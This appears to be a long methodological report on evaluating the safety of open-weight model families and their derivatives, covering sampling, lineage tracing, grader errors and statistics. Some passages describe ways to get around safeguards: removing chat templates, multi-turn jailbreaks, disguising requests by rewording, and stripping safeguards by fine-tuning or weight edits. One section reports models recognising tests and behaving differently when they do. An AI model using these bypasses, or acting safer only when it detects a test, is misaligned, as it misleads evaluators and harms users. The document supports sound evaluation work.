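The plan combines several selection rules because each helps answer a different question. A random sample of derivatives needs a separate budget and probably a shorter test.

| Rule | Question it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Most used members | What are most users exposed to? | Less popular models that an attacker might prefer |
| Most capable members | How much harm could misuse do? | Weaker safeguards in smaller models |
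| Smallest, middle and largest members | Does the result change with size? | A peak or dip between the tested sizes |
| Random derivatives | What share of derivatives fail? | Rare failures, and the reasons for common ones |

Testing a small number of the most used models can cover a large share of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* examined the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Because many models recurred from week to week, this produced only 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on Hugging Face, but they accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The paper also found that vLLM, a program for running language models, was repeatedly downloading an old 125-million-parameter model for software tests, so for some analyses it counted downloads only in a model's first year. An evaluator who used the same filter would also exclude the considerable real use of older models.

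The right model for estimating worst-case harm is the one most capable of causing the harm in question. A coding model may be better at cyberattacks than a larger general model. Few attackers could run the largest Qwen3.8 model at 16-bit precision, so it also makes sense to test the most capable model that runs on a single workstation.

Testing the smallest, middle and largest models in a family shows whether results rise or fall overall with size. But if refusals are weakest at 4B, tests at 1B, 9B and 400B will miss that. The plan above therefore covers all six sizes in one release and only the smallest and largest in another.

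A random sample is the only one of the four that supports a numerical claim about models nobody has tested.

### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator draws 60 derivatives at random and none fails. The failure rate among all derivatives could still be well above zero. If a share *p* of them would fail, each draw has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing, and all 60 pass with probability (1 − *p*)^60. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

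(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

The limit for *n* clean draws is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 60 draws the limit is 5%, or about 8,500 of the roughly 170,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

| Random draws, no failures | Upper limit on failure rate | Derivatives that could still fail, out of 170,000 |
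|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 25,500 |
| 60 | 5% | 8,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 170 |

The actual failure rate may be far below the limit. The limit depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size, so 60 draws would give about the same limit for 17,000 derivatives as for 170,000. A single failure among the 60 raises the limit to 7.7%.

The calculation assumes that the test catches every failing model. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 6%. The calculation also assumes that the models were drawn at random. The first 60 results of a Hugging Face search aren't a random sample, because the site ranks them.

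A simple random sample can also miss whole categories of derivative. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Llama-3.2-1B had 845 fine-tunes, 617 adapters, 230 quantised copies and 25 merges. A random sample of 60 would contain no merges about 41% of the time. An evaluator who wants to test merges has to sample them separately, and each category then needs a large enough sample of its own. If fifteen models drawn from one category all pass, the failure rate in that category could still be 18%.

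### Counting models or counting downloads

Drawing repositories with equal probability estimates the share of models that fail. Drawing them in proportion to their downloads estimates the share of downloads that go to failing models. Let *f* be 1 for a derivative that fails and 0 for one that passes, let *d* be its number of downloads, and let *N* be the number of derivatives. The two quantities are:

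Share of models = Σ*f* / *N*

Share of downloads = Σ(*d* × *f*) / Σ*d*

The percentage of models that fail a safety evaluation can differ greatly from their percentage of downloads. For example, a model family might have ten derivatives, one with 9,100 downloads and nine with 100 each. If only the popular one passes, 90% of the derivatives fail, but they account for 9% of downloads. If only the popular one fails, the failure rate is 10%, but that one model accounts for 91% of downloads.

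Downloads are spread unevenly across models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed 55% of the models on Hugging Face but only 2.4% of downloads. If Qwen derivatives follow the same pattern, more than half of a sample that gives every model an equal chance of selection will be models with fewer than 200 downloads. That sample is suitable for studying what people publish, but sampling in proportion to downloads is better for studying what users encounter. If 60 draws weighted by downloads all pass, up to 5% of downloads may still go to failing models. This result puts no useful limit on the number of failing models, because thousands of them could share that 5%.

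Download counts are also an imperfect way to weight the sample. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every file downloaded in GGUF, a common format for quantised copies, so someone who downloads a repository containing eight versions adds eight to the count. Sampling by these counts will therefore somewhat favour quantised copies.

### Finding derivatives

Both kinds of sample need a list of derivatives, and most such lists rely on the base_model field in the model card, the file that describes a model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the uploader enters the parent's name in this field, or several names for a merge. Hugging Face then infers whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge, unless the uploader has specified this. The model gets a searchable tag, such as "base_model:finetune:" followed by the parent's name.

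An evaluator can collect these tags automatically. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did so for 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Hugging Face returns at most 1,000 models per request, so they went through the results page by page. Without the model cards, the metadata took up only about 500 megabytes.

The search has to continue through every generation of derivatives. Laufer and colleagues describe an IBM model with 146 derivatives, only 18 of which came directly from the original. The rest were derivatives of derivatives, so a search for the IBM model's name alone would have missed 88% of the total. The search also has to cover every version of the parent, because some uploaders name the base model as the parent and others name the instruction-tuned one.

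Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent model. Some of the others have no parent to name, so this doesn't mean that 70% of derivatives lack a parent tag. They also report that over half of models have no model card, whereas Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67%. The studies collected their data at different times and may have treated empty cards differently. The disagreement matters little here, because a card can exist without naming a parent.

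The kind of change made to a model is often unknown even when its parent is known. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half had no record of how they were derived. The researchers trained a classifier to infer this from each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. This raised the number of derivation chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788 and showed that fine-tuning was heavily under-reported.

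Configuration files can also help find untagged derivatives. They list the model's architecture, and some still contain the name of the model the uploader started from. An untagged model with a Qwen architecture may be a Qwen derivative, though someone may have trained it from scratch. OpenLLaMA, for example, has the same architecture as Llama but independently trained weights.

Some parentage claims are false or disputed. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recounts a case from July 2025 in which an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Qwen2.5-14B. Statistical profiles of the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. If Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Qwen, a search for Qwen tags would have missed it.

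### Inferring parentage from weights or outputs

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights still resemble its parent's. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) introduced a way to build whole family trees from this resemblance. The method links models whose weights are closest and uses how weights change during training to work out which came first.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, quickly compares a model with 37 well-known models. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7B model, instead of the full 15 gigabytes, and compares them with samples from the same positions in the known models. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, where 1 means identical, and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

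In tests on real models with documented parents, the tool picked the right parent in all 13 cases and accepted none of 107 wrong pairings. By the rule of three, the false-match rate could still be as high as 2.8%, and the error rate in picking parents could be as high as about 21%. These limits are optimistic because the 107 pairings reuse a small number of models that Bin Adil and Aamir did not choose at random.

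The tool can't detect distillation, because a distilled model need not share any weights with its teacher. It also found no match for a model whose makers had added layers. At 4 bits or below, it can't reliably distinguish a quantised copy from a light fine-tune. It can estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, but only if the user supplies a list of possible parents. In one published case, the largest error in these estimates was 0.011.

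Weights are not available for a product that runs only on a company's servers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that uses outputs instead. It checks whether a model's outputs are closer to those of a suspected parent than chance would explain, using unrelated models for comparison. On more than 600 models of up to 4B parameters, 90 to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90% of all real relationships.

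Similar outputs don't show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) infers the order from the probabilities that models assign to given text. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and models later derived from it largely inherit that increase. If model B assigns a higher probability than model A to one set of examples, and their probabilities match on everything else, A is probably B's parent. The method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the actual training examples, compared with about 17% for guessing in most of their test trees. But they built those trees themselves, knew which tasks the fine-tuning had covered and left out merged models. An evaluator working with thousands of unknown Qwen derivatives has none of these advantages.

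Reported accuracy also depends on where the correct answers come from. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) takes its known parent-child pairs from the base-model field, so agreement with them is weak evidence that a method can correct mistakes in that field. Bin Adil and Aamir avoided this problem by using documentation from the organisations that published the models.

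For a sample of 60, an evaluator can build the list from tags and configuration files, draw from it at random, and check the parentage of only the models drawn. At about two minutes each, checking 60 models with modelDNA would take two hours, and checking 170,000 would take about 236 days. If a drawn model turns out not to be a Qwen derivative, the evaluator can discard it and draw another without biasing the sample. The claim does not cover derivatives missing from the list.

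### How published studies choose their models

Han and Takahashi give an unusually full account of how they chose derivatives. They ranked models of 1B to 2B parameters by number of derivatives and took the top four, including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They used tags to find 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of these models, and kept the 1,298 whose descriptions contained relevant keywords. A language model then checked how well each description covered the task, method, data and safety, and they picked a varied set by hand. Their main study covered 14 models, made up of two of the four original models and some of their derivatives.

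For Qwen3-1.7B, this process reduced 562 derivatives to four, including one that its maker had deliberately trained on harmful data. That variety suits Han and Takahashi's purpose, which was to test a method of repairing safeguards, but the failure rate in such a set does not indicate the rate among all 562. They say that their selection favours well-documented models and is not a random sample. It also leaves out merges and quantised copies, because they searched only for fine-tunes and adapters.

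Most samples are less systematic. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested ten unmodified models of 1B to 7B parameters, chosen because they were popular and most of the families came in more than one size. These choices suit a study of organisations with little computing power. But the sample contains no large models or ordinary fine-tunes, and it has at most two sizes per family, which is too few to show whether a trend with model size is linear.

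The sample is also less varied than its list of six families suggests. Two of the ten models are listed as DeepSeek-R1 at 1.5B and 7B. R1 itself is far larger, so these must be DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Two others are listed as Qwen, so four of the ten are Qwen models or derived from them. An inventory that recorded each model's parent would have shown this before testing began.

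## Making results comparable between models

An evaluator comparing models has to make sure that differences in their scores come from the weights and not from the test. Several settings change a safety score even when the weights stay the same, some by more than the gap between two competing models.

Using identical settings for every model does not make the results fully comparable. Each instruction-tuned model has its own prompt format, or chat template, and a Llama model given Qwen's template would be at a disadvantage. For the main test, it is sensible to run each model with its own template and recommended settings, because most people will run it that way. The evaluator can then repeat part of the test with one setting held the same for all models to see whether the ranking depends on that setting.

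### Settings that change the score

Leaving out the chat template can nearly triple the attack success rate. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models with and without the template on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | With chat template | Without |
|---|---|---|
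| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 17.8% |

Llama looks safer than Qwen with the chat template but slightly worse without it. When the researchers removed only the markers that show who is speaking, Qwen's rate rose to 48.8% and Llama's to 22.3%. Evaluators should report results with and without the template separately, because an evaluator can omit it by accident and an attacker with the weights can omit it on purpose.

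A system prompt, or set of standing instructions, mostly changes how readily a model refuses and has much less effect on how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects by giving 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. *H* is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

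Discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more requests of both kinds. Average *c* was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering. All 13 models had a lower *c* with the prompts that stressed refusing, while changes in *d′* were smaller and less consistent. The three proprietary models answered at most 30 requests each, so most of the evidence comes from the ten open-weight models.

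If *d′* is 2.4, a model with the lower criterion refuses 82% of unsafe requests and 6.7% of safe ones. With the higher criterion, it refuses 74% and 4.0%. A test of only unsafe requests would show the 8-point gain in safety but not the extra refusals of safe requests.

Users can also switch reasoning on or off in Qwen3 models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) measured the share of harmful answers with reasoning on and off.

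| Qwen3 model | Latif and colleagues: off | On | *When Models Outthink Their Safety*: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | – | – |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | – | – |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 14B | – | – | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 32B | – | – | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Reasoning made every model less safe, although the 8B difference in the first study could be chance. *SafeRBench* (2025) found the same for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models but the opposite for mid-sized ones, which refused more when they reasoned. The three studies used different requests and graders, so the effect on mid-sized models is unsettled, and an evaluator should test with reasoning both on and off. In the 8B row, changing the test roughly doubled the rate, a far larger effect than switching reasoning on, so an absolute rate means little by itself.

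A model can write harmful content in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can read both. When Latif and colleagues counted harmful content in either place, reasoning raised the rate by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 to 9.1 when they counted answers alone. In one example from *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent.sh, NVIDIA's Nemotron model worked through a dangerous chemical synthesis in its reasoning, then refused to explain it in its answer.

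Reasoning models also sometimes fail to produce an answer. In one test by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B, a derivative of a Qwen2.5 model, answered 63.8% of the requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the model's behavior would be the same.

Temperature affects how consistently a model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7B to 12B parameters on 876 harmful requests, running each request five times at each of four temperatures. It graded every reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, the grade still changed between runs for 5 to 12% of requests, depending on the model. Rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent grading probably explain this. At temperature 1.0, which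 Qwen recommends for its largest Qwen3.8 model, the grade changed for 13 to 24%.

Many of these changes cancel out over a long test, but not reliably. Latif and colleagues ran the same models twice at temperature 0 with matching settings. One derivative's harmful-response rate was 3.0 points above the original's in one run and 5.5 points below it in the other. The researchers then switched to eight replies per prompt for their main result. Larsen suggests one reply at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

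Many studies try each request several times and count it as successful if any attempt works. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a 1% chance, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. But if one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, the rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 90. Evaluators therefore can't calculate a many-attempt rate from a single-attempt rate alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting both the rate per attempt and the cumulative rate.

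Language can matter more than any of these. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports GPT-4o's grades for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to about 315 requests in each of ten languages. GPT-4o marked 9 English replies and 129 Swahili replies as unsafe. It marked another 94 Swahili replies as invalid, so the test is less informative about Swahili than it appears from the totals.

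An evaluator who sends requests to a hosting company may not be testing the published weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of open-weight models differ in which variants they offer and in how much text a model can take in. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may serve quantised copies without disclosing it. Neither paper measured how these differences affect refusals, but hosts' filters can have a large effect, as Concordia AI's shutdown test of a DeepSeek model showed. Running the downloaded weights directly avoids the problem. Otherwise, the evaluator should exclude requests that the host blocked before they reached the model, as Ubicloud did with three requests to Kimi K2.6.

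### Single-turn and multi-turn tests

A single-turn test sends one message and grades the reply. In a multi-turn test, the attacker continues the conversation and can respond to a refusal. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, ran both kinds of test on eight open-weight models. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, including the platform that ran these tests. The paper recommends that companies adopt such products.

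In the single-turn part, each model received 1,024 prompts from a private database. In the multi-turn part, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo acted as the attacker and also judged whether each attack had succeeded. The attacks covered 96 harmful aims and used five strategies, such as role play, gradual escalation and splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces. Conversations averaged five to ten turns.

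| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The type of test changes the models' ranking as well as their rates. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20b tie on single-turn prompts but are almost 15 points apart in multi-turn conversations. Gemma has the fourth-highest single-turn rate and the lowest multi-turn rate. Chang and colleagues suggest that Google's emphasis on alignment explains this, but Gemma is also by far the smallest model here and may fail at some harmful tasks because it lacks the ability to do them.

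The paper describes multi-turn attacks as 2 to 10 times as successful as single-turn ones, although its own figures give 1.7 to 8.5 times. These ratios don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation, because the single-turn and multi-turn tests used different requests and only the multi-turn attacker could adapt. The number of conversations per model is also unclear. The paper gives a total of 499, but an even split of about 62 per model could not produce a rate of 86.18%. The study is good evidence that a low single-turn rate does not imply resistance to a persistent attacker, but weaker evidence for the exact multi-turn rates, which the paper says may differ in a rerun.

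Other adaptive tests also find many more failures than fixed ones. Ubicloud's study scored models' safety from 0 to 100 (safest), first on published benchmarks and then against an AI agent that invented new attacks. Kimi K2.6 fell from 93.8 to 58.1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 95.0 to 90.0. The adaptive test also graded the models' reasoning, so the new attacks alone may not account for the drop. *AgenticEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrote test questions over several rounds to target the failures found so far, and the share of safe responses from OpenAI's GPT-5 on questions about the EU's AI Act fell from 72.5% to 36.4%.

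An adaptive test gives each model different questions, which makes scores harder to compare. In Ubicloud's study, each adaptive score for one type of risk was based on only 12 to 15 attacks, so one more failure could move it by about 8 points. Fixed tests, however, can become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports pass rates of 92 to 94% on several refusal tests in a widely used collection, compared with 67% on HarmBench. A practical compromise is to develop attacks adaptively against several models, then freeze the resulting conversations or strategies and use them on all models.

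### Errors from the grader

Most evaluations produce too many replies for people to read, so a program labels the harmful ones. Some programs search for refusal phrases such as "I can't help". Others are classifiers trained for the task, or general language models given written instructions, usually called LLM judges.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a classifier and three LLM judges with human labels on 596 replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that people considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the grader flagged. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. The LLM judges' precision ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall from only 0.06 to 0.65.

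Suppose a model gives 60 harmful replies to 200 requests, a true rate of 30%. At those error rates, the classifier would flag about 70 replies, for a measured rate of 35%. The LLM judge with the highest recall would give a rate between 21 and 24%, and the one with the lowest about 2%. An evaluator who knows a grader's precision and recall can correct the number of flagged replies by multiplying it by precision and dividing by recall. For the classifier, 70 × 0.835 ÷ 0.974 gives the true figure of 60.

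The correction works only if the error rates are accurate for the model being evaluated. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that LLM judges performed close to chance on replies to adversarial attacks, and that their accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and model. A grader can therefore favour one model over another. In *MultiBreak* (2026), switching between two graders changed the attack success rate by about 30% for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B.

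*GuidedBench* (2025) reported better results when it compared three LLM judges with two experts on 700 replies. The judges agreed with the experts 88.5 to 97.1% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 93.4% of the time. Graders can evidently do well on some sets of replies, but not necessarily on others, which is a reason to check each grader on the replies it will grade.

Graders can also miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a grader missed 26 harmful replies out of 270 and wrongly flagged 10. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept speech, the grader missed 3 out of 500 but wrongly flagged 43. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with related but harmless material, such as advice on prevention.

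Graders can label a reply harmful even when it is useless, as when a model agrees to explain how to make a weapon but then only restates the request. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) notes that its grader's "harmful" label includes replies that only begin to comply or repeat the request. Graders that search for refusal phrases are especially prone to this error because they count anything other than a refusal as a success. *PandaGuard* (2025) found that such a grader reported much higher success rates than LLM judges and agreed with them barely more than expected by chance. Scoring refusal and usefulness separately avoids this error.

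Evaluators should have people label a random sample of replies from each model, without showing them the model's name or the automatic grade. The sample should include replies that the automatic grader passed, because checking only flagged replies can't show what it missed.

### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

Most safety tests are public, so their questions can end up in training data. A model may then refuse those exact questions but answer similar ones, and its score will make it look safer than it is. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checked the data for its own safety training against three tests. In that data, it found 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of 520 from AdvBench. Outsiders can't run this check on Qwen because Alibaba does not publish Qwen's training data.

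Evaluators can look for signs of leakage, meaning that test questions were in a model's training data. One method is to give the model the first part of each question and see whether it reproduces the rest, as researchers did with Qwen2.5 and mathematics problems. Another is to write new questions on the same subjects and compare the scores. Rewording the old questions is less informative, because new wording can also disguise a request. When Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles, Qwen2.5-1.5B's compliance rose from 13.1% to 91.5% in the most effective style, an increase that reflects the disguise more than leakage. Leakage is a particular problem when comparing releases, because a recently published test may be in only the newer model's training data.

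A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models to distinguish test conversations from ordinary ones. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test conversation as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. Models of up to 2B parameters were close to chance. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, and people scored 0.819. Instruction tuning raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

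Much of this ability depended on the format of the prompts. When the researchers used prompts whose format no longer indicated whether they came from a test, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma2-9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is practically chance.

Researchers disagree about how models' recognition of tests changes with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported steady growth. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within each family, with 11 models from Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and found no smooth trend. These studies measured what could be read from a model's internal state, which often contains more information than its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between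 tests and ordinary use in all six models it examined, from the Qwen3, Olmo3, Gemma4 and Nemotron3 families. The largest had 49B parameters, so the result may not hold for a model with 2.4T.

Recognising a test affects a model's safety score only if it changes the model's behaviour. Nayan and colleagues added a sentence to harmful requests and measured average compliance across 35 models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the reply lowered compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it further, to 12.2%. Simple attempts to game the test would not explain both results. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 points in Qwen2-7B. Evaluators can check for such effects by sending the same requests with and without the features that mark them as a test.

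### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Even with identical settings and a perfect grader, a difference between two models could be chance. Suppose an evaluator sends the same 200 prompts to an old model and a new one. The old model fails 24 (12%) and the new one fails 36 (18%). If the evaluator treats these as two independent samples, the standard error of the 6-point difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) = 3.6 points

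The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about −1 to 13 points. It includes zero, so the new model might be no worse than the old one.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Sorting the prompts by outcome gives more information.

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | 158 | 18 |
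| **Old model fails** | 6 | 18 |

The 158 prompts that both models pass and the 18 that both fail contribute nothing to the difference. It comes entirely from the 18 prompts that only the new model fails and the 6 that only the old one fails. The paired standard error is

√(18 + 6 − (18 − 6)² / 200) / 200 = 2.4 points

The interval is now about 1 to 11 points, which excludes zero. Whether an increase of that size is acceptable is a separate decision.

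Pairing helps because some prompts are harder than others for both models. If their failures were unrelated, both models would fail on about 4 of the same prompts, but here they both fail on 18. Two independent samples might differ because one contained more hard prompts, and the wider interval allows for that difference, which can't arise when both models get the same prompts. Independent samples would need about 435 prompts per model to achieve the same precision.

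Latif and colleagues used McNemar's test, which gives a 2.3% probability that chance alone would split the 24 disagreements at least as unevenly as 18 to 6.

Each model should answer each prompt several times, because pairing does not remove the random variation between runs. Replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the evaluator should average them and treat each prompt as one observation. Eight replies to each of 200 prompts therefore give 200 observations, not 1,600. If one model gives no answer to a prompt, the paired comparison has to exclude that prompt for both models, and the evaluator should report how many prompts were excluded for this reason.

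### Many models and many tests

Evaluating a family usually involves more than one comparison. An evaluator who compares 20 models with a reference model on 5 tests makes 100 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5 would look significant even if no model truly differed from the reference. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.4%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, a result is significant only if its probability under chance alone is below 0.05%, so the 2.3% result above would no longer count. This protects well against false alarms but can hide real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported. Nayan and colleagues used it on all 666 pairs of their 37 models,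 and 381 differences remained significant, but they warn against reading much into the order of the top few models.

A wide spread of scores does not show which models differ. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) reported average safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2%, and an overall statistical test found that the models differed. But each model answered only 25 prompts on each of ten topics. A score of 80% on 25 prompts has a margin of error of about ±16 points, so most rankings on a single topic would be unreliable.

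An evaluator can avoid many false alarms by choosing the most important comparisons before seeing any results, then rerunning any surprising differences on new prompts. If 5 false alarms were retested at the same 5% threshold, an average of 0.25 would appear significant again.

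## How safety results change with model size

Larger models contain more knowledge, so their answers to harmful requests are more useful to an attacker. They also often refuse more of those requests. A single safety score combines these two effects, so it can rise or fall with size depending on which effect is stronger.

### Compliance and competence

Compliance is how often a model goes along with a harmful request, and competence is how often its answer is good enough to use when it does. The figures in this example are invented.

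| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 60% | 10% |
| Competence | 10% | 80% |
| Harmful and usable answers | 6% | 8% |
| Compliance without safeguards | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful and usable answers without safeguards | 9.5% | 76% |

Measured by usable answers, the large model is slightly more dangerous than the small one, although it appears six times as safe when only refusals are tested. Without safeguards, it is eight times as dangerous. The safety gap, which is the difference between results with and without safeguards, is 3.5 percentage points for the small model and 68 for the large one.

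Multiplying the two rates assumes that a model is as competent on the requests it accepts as on those it refuses. If the large model mainly refuses the requests it could answer best, the 8% estimate is too high.

A similar calculation works well for robot planning. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models tasks such as putting down a knife with a child nearby. A program checked whether each plan achieved its goal and whether it avoided the danger. Multiplying those two rates almost perfectly predicted the share of plans that did both (R² = 0.99).

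Among the 18 open models, which ranged from 3B to 671B, a tenfold increase in size added 26.8 percentage points to the rate of workable plans but only 4.5 to the rate of avoiding danger. Between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-405B, workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5% of tasks, and danger avoidance rose from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying these rates gives an increase from 0.2% to 27% for plans that were workable and safe, and from 0.3% to 25% for plans that were workable and dangerous. Both kinds of plan were far more common with the larger model, so an evaluator could truthfully report either increase.

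Compliance is harder to measure in small models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same replies from fine-tuned Llama models for compliance and for harmfulness, and found that the two scores agreed more in larger models. In a 1B model, they often moved in opposite directions during training. The paper suggests that small models' less coherent replies affect the graders, so human checks matter most for the smallest models in a family.

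### The safety gap in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured compliance and competence separately in ten models, from 0.5B to 405B parameters. It measured competence with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test knowledge related to weapons and attacks but are themselves harmless. The researchers took the option with the highest probability of the four as the model's answer, so that a refusal could not hide the model's knowledge.

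To measure compliance, the researchers used a language model to generate 1,111 open-ended harmful requests on the same three subjects. An automatic grader judged whether each reply complied. They then multiplied the two rates to estimate usable dangerous capability.

They then removed the safeguards in two ways, by a short round of further training and by directly editing the weights, and repeated the tests. The edit failed on the smallest Qwen model, and they could not make a good edited version of the largest Llama. The table therefore gives only the results of further training, for biology only. The gap is in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

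| Model | Knowledge | Compliance, as published | Compliance, safeguards removed | Usable capability, as published | Usable capability, safeguards removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 1% | 33% | 32 |
| Llama 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 2% | 47% | 45 |
| Llama 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0% | 53% | 53 |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 15% | 64% | 49 |
| Llama 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 3% | 68% | 65 |
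| Qwen 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | 38% | 23% | −15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 50% | 53% | 3 |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 32% | 74% | 41 |
| Qwen 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 16% | 78% | 62 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 18% | 77% | 60 |

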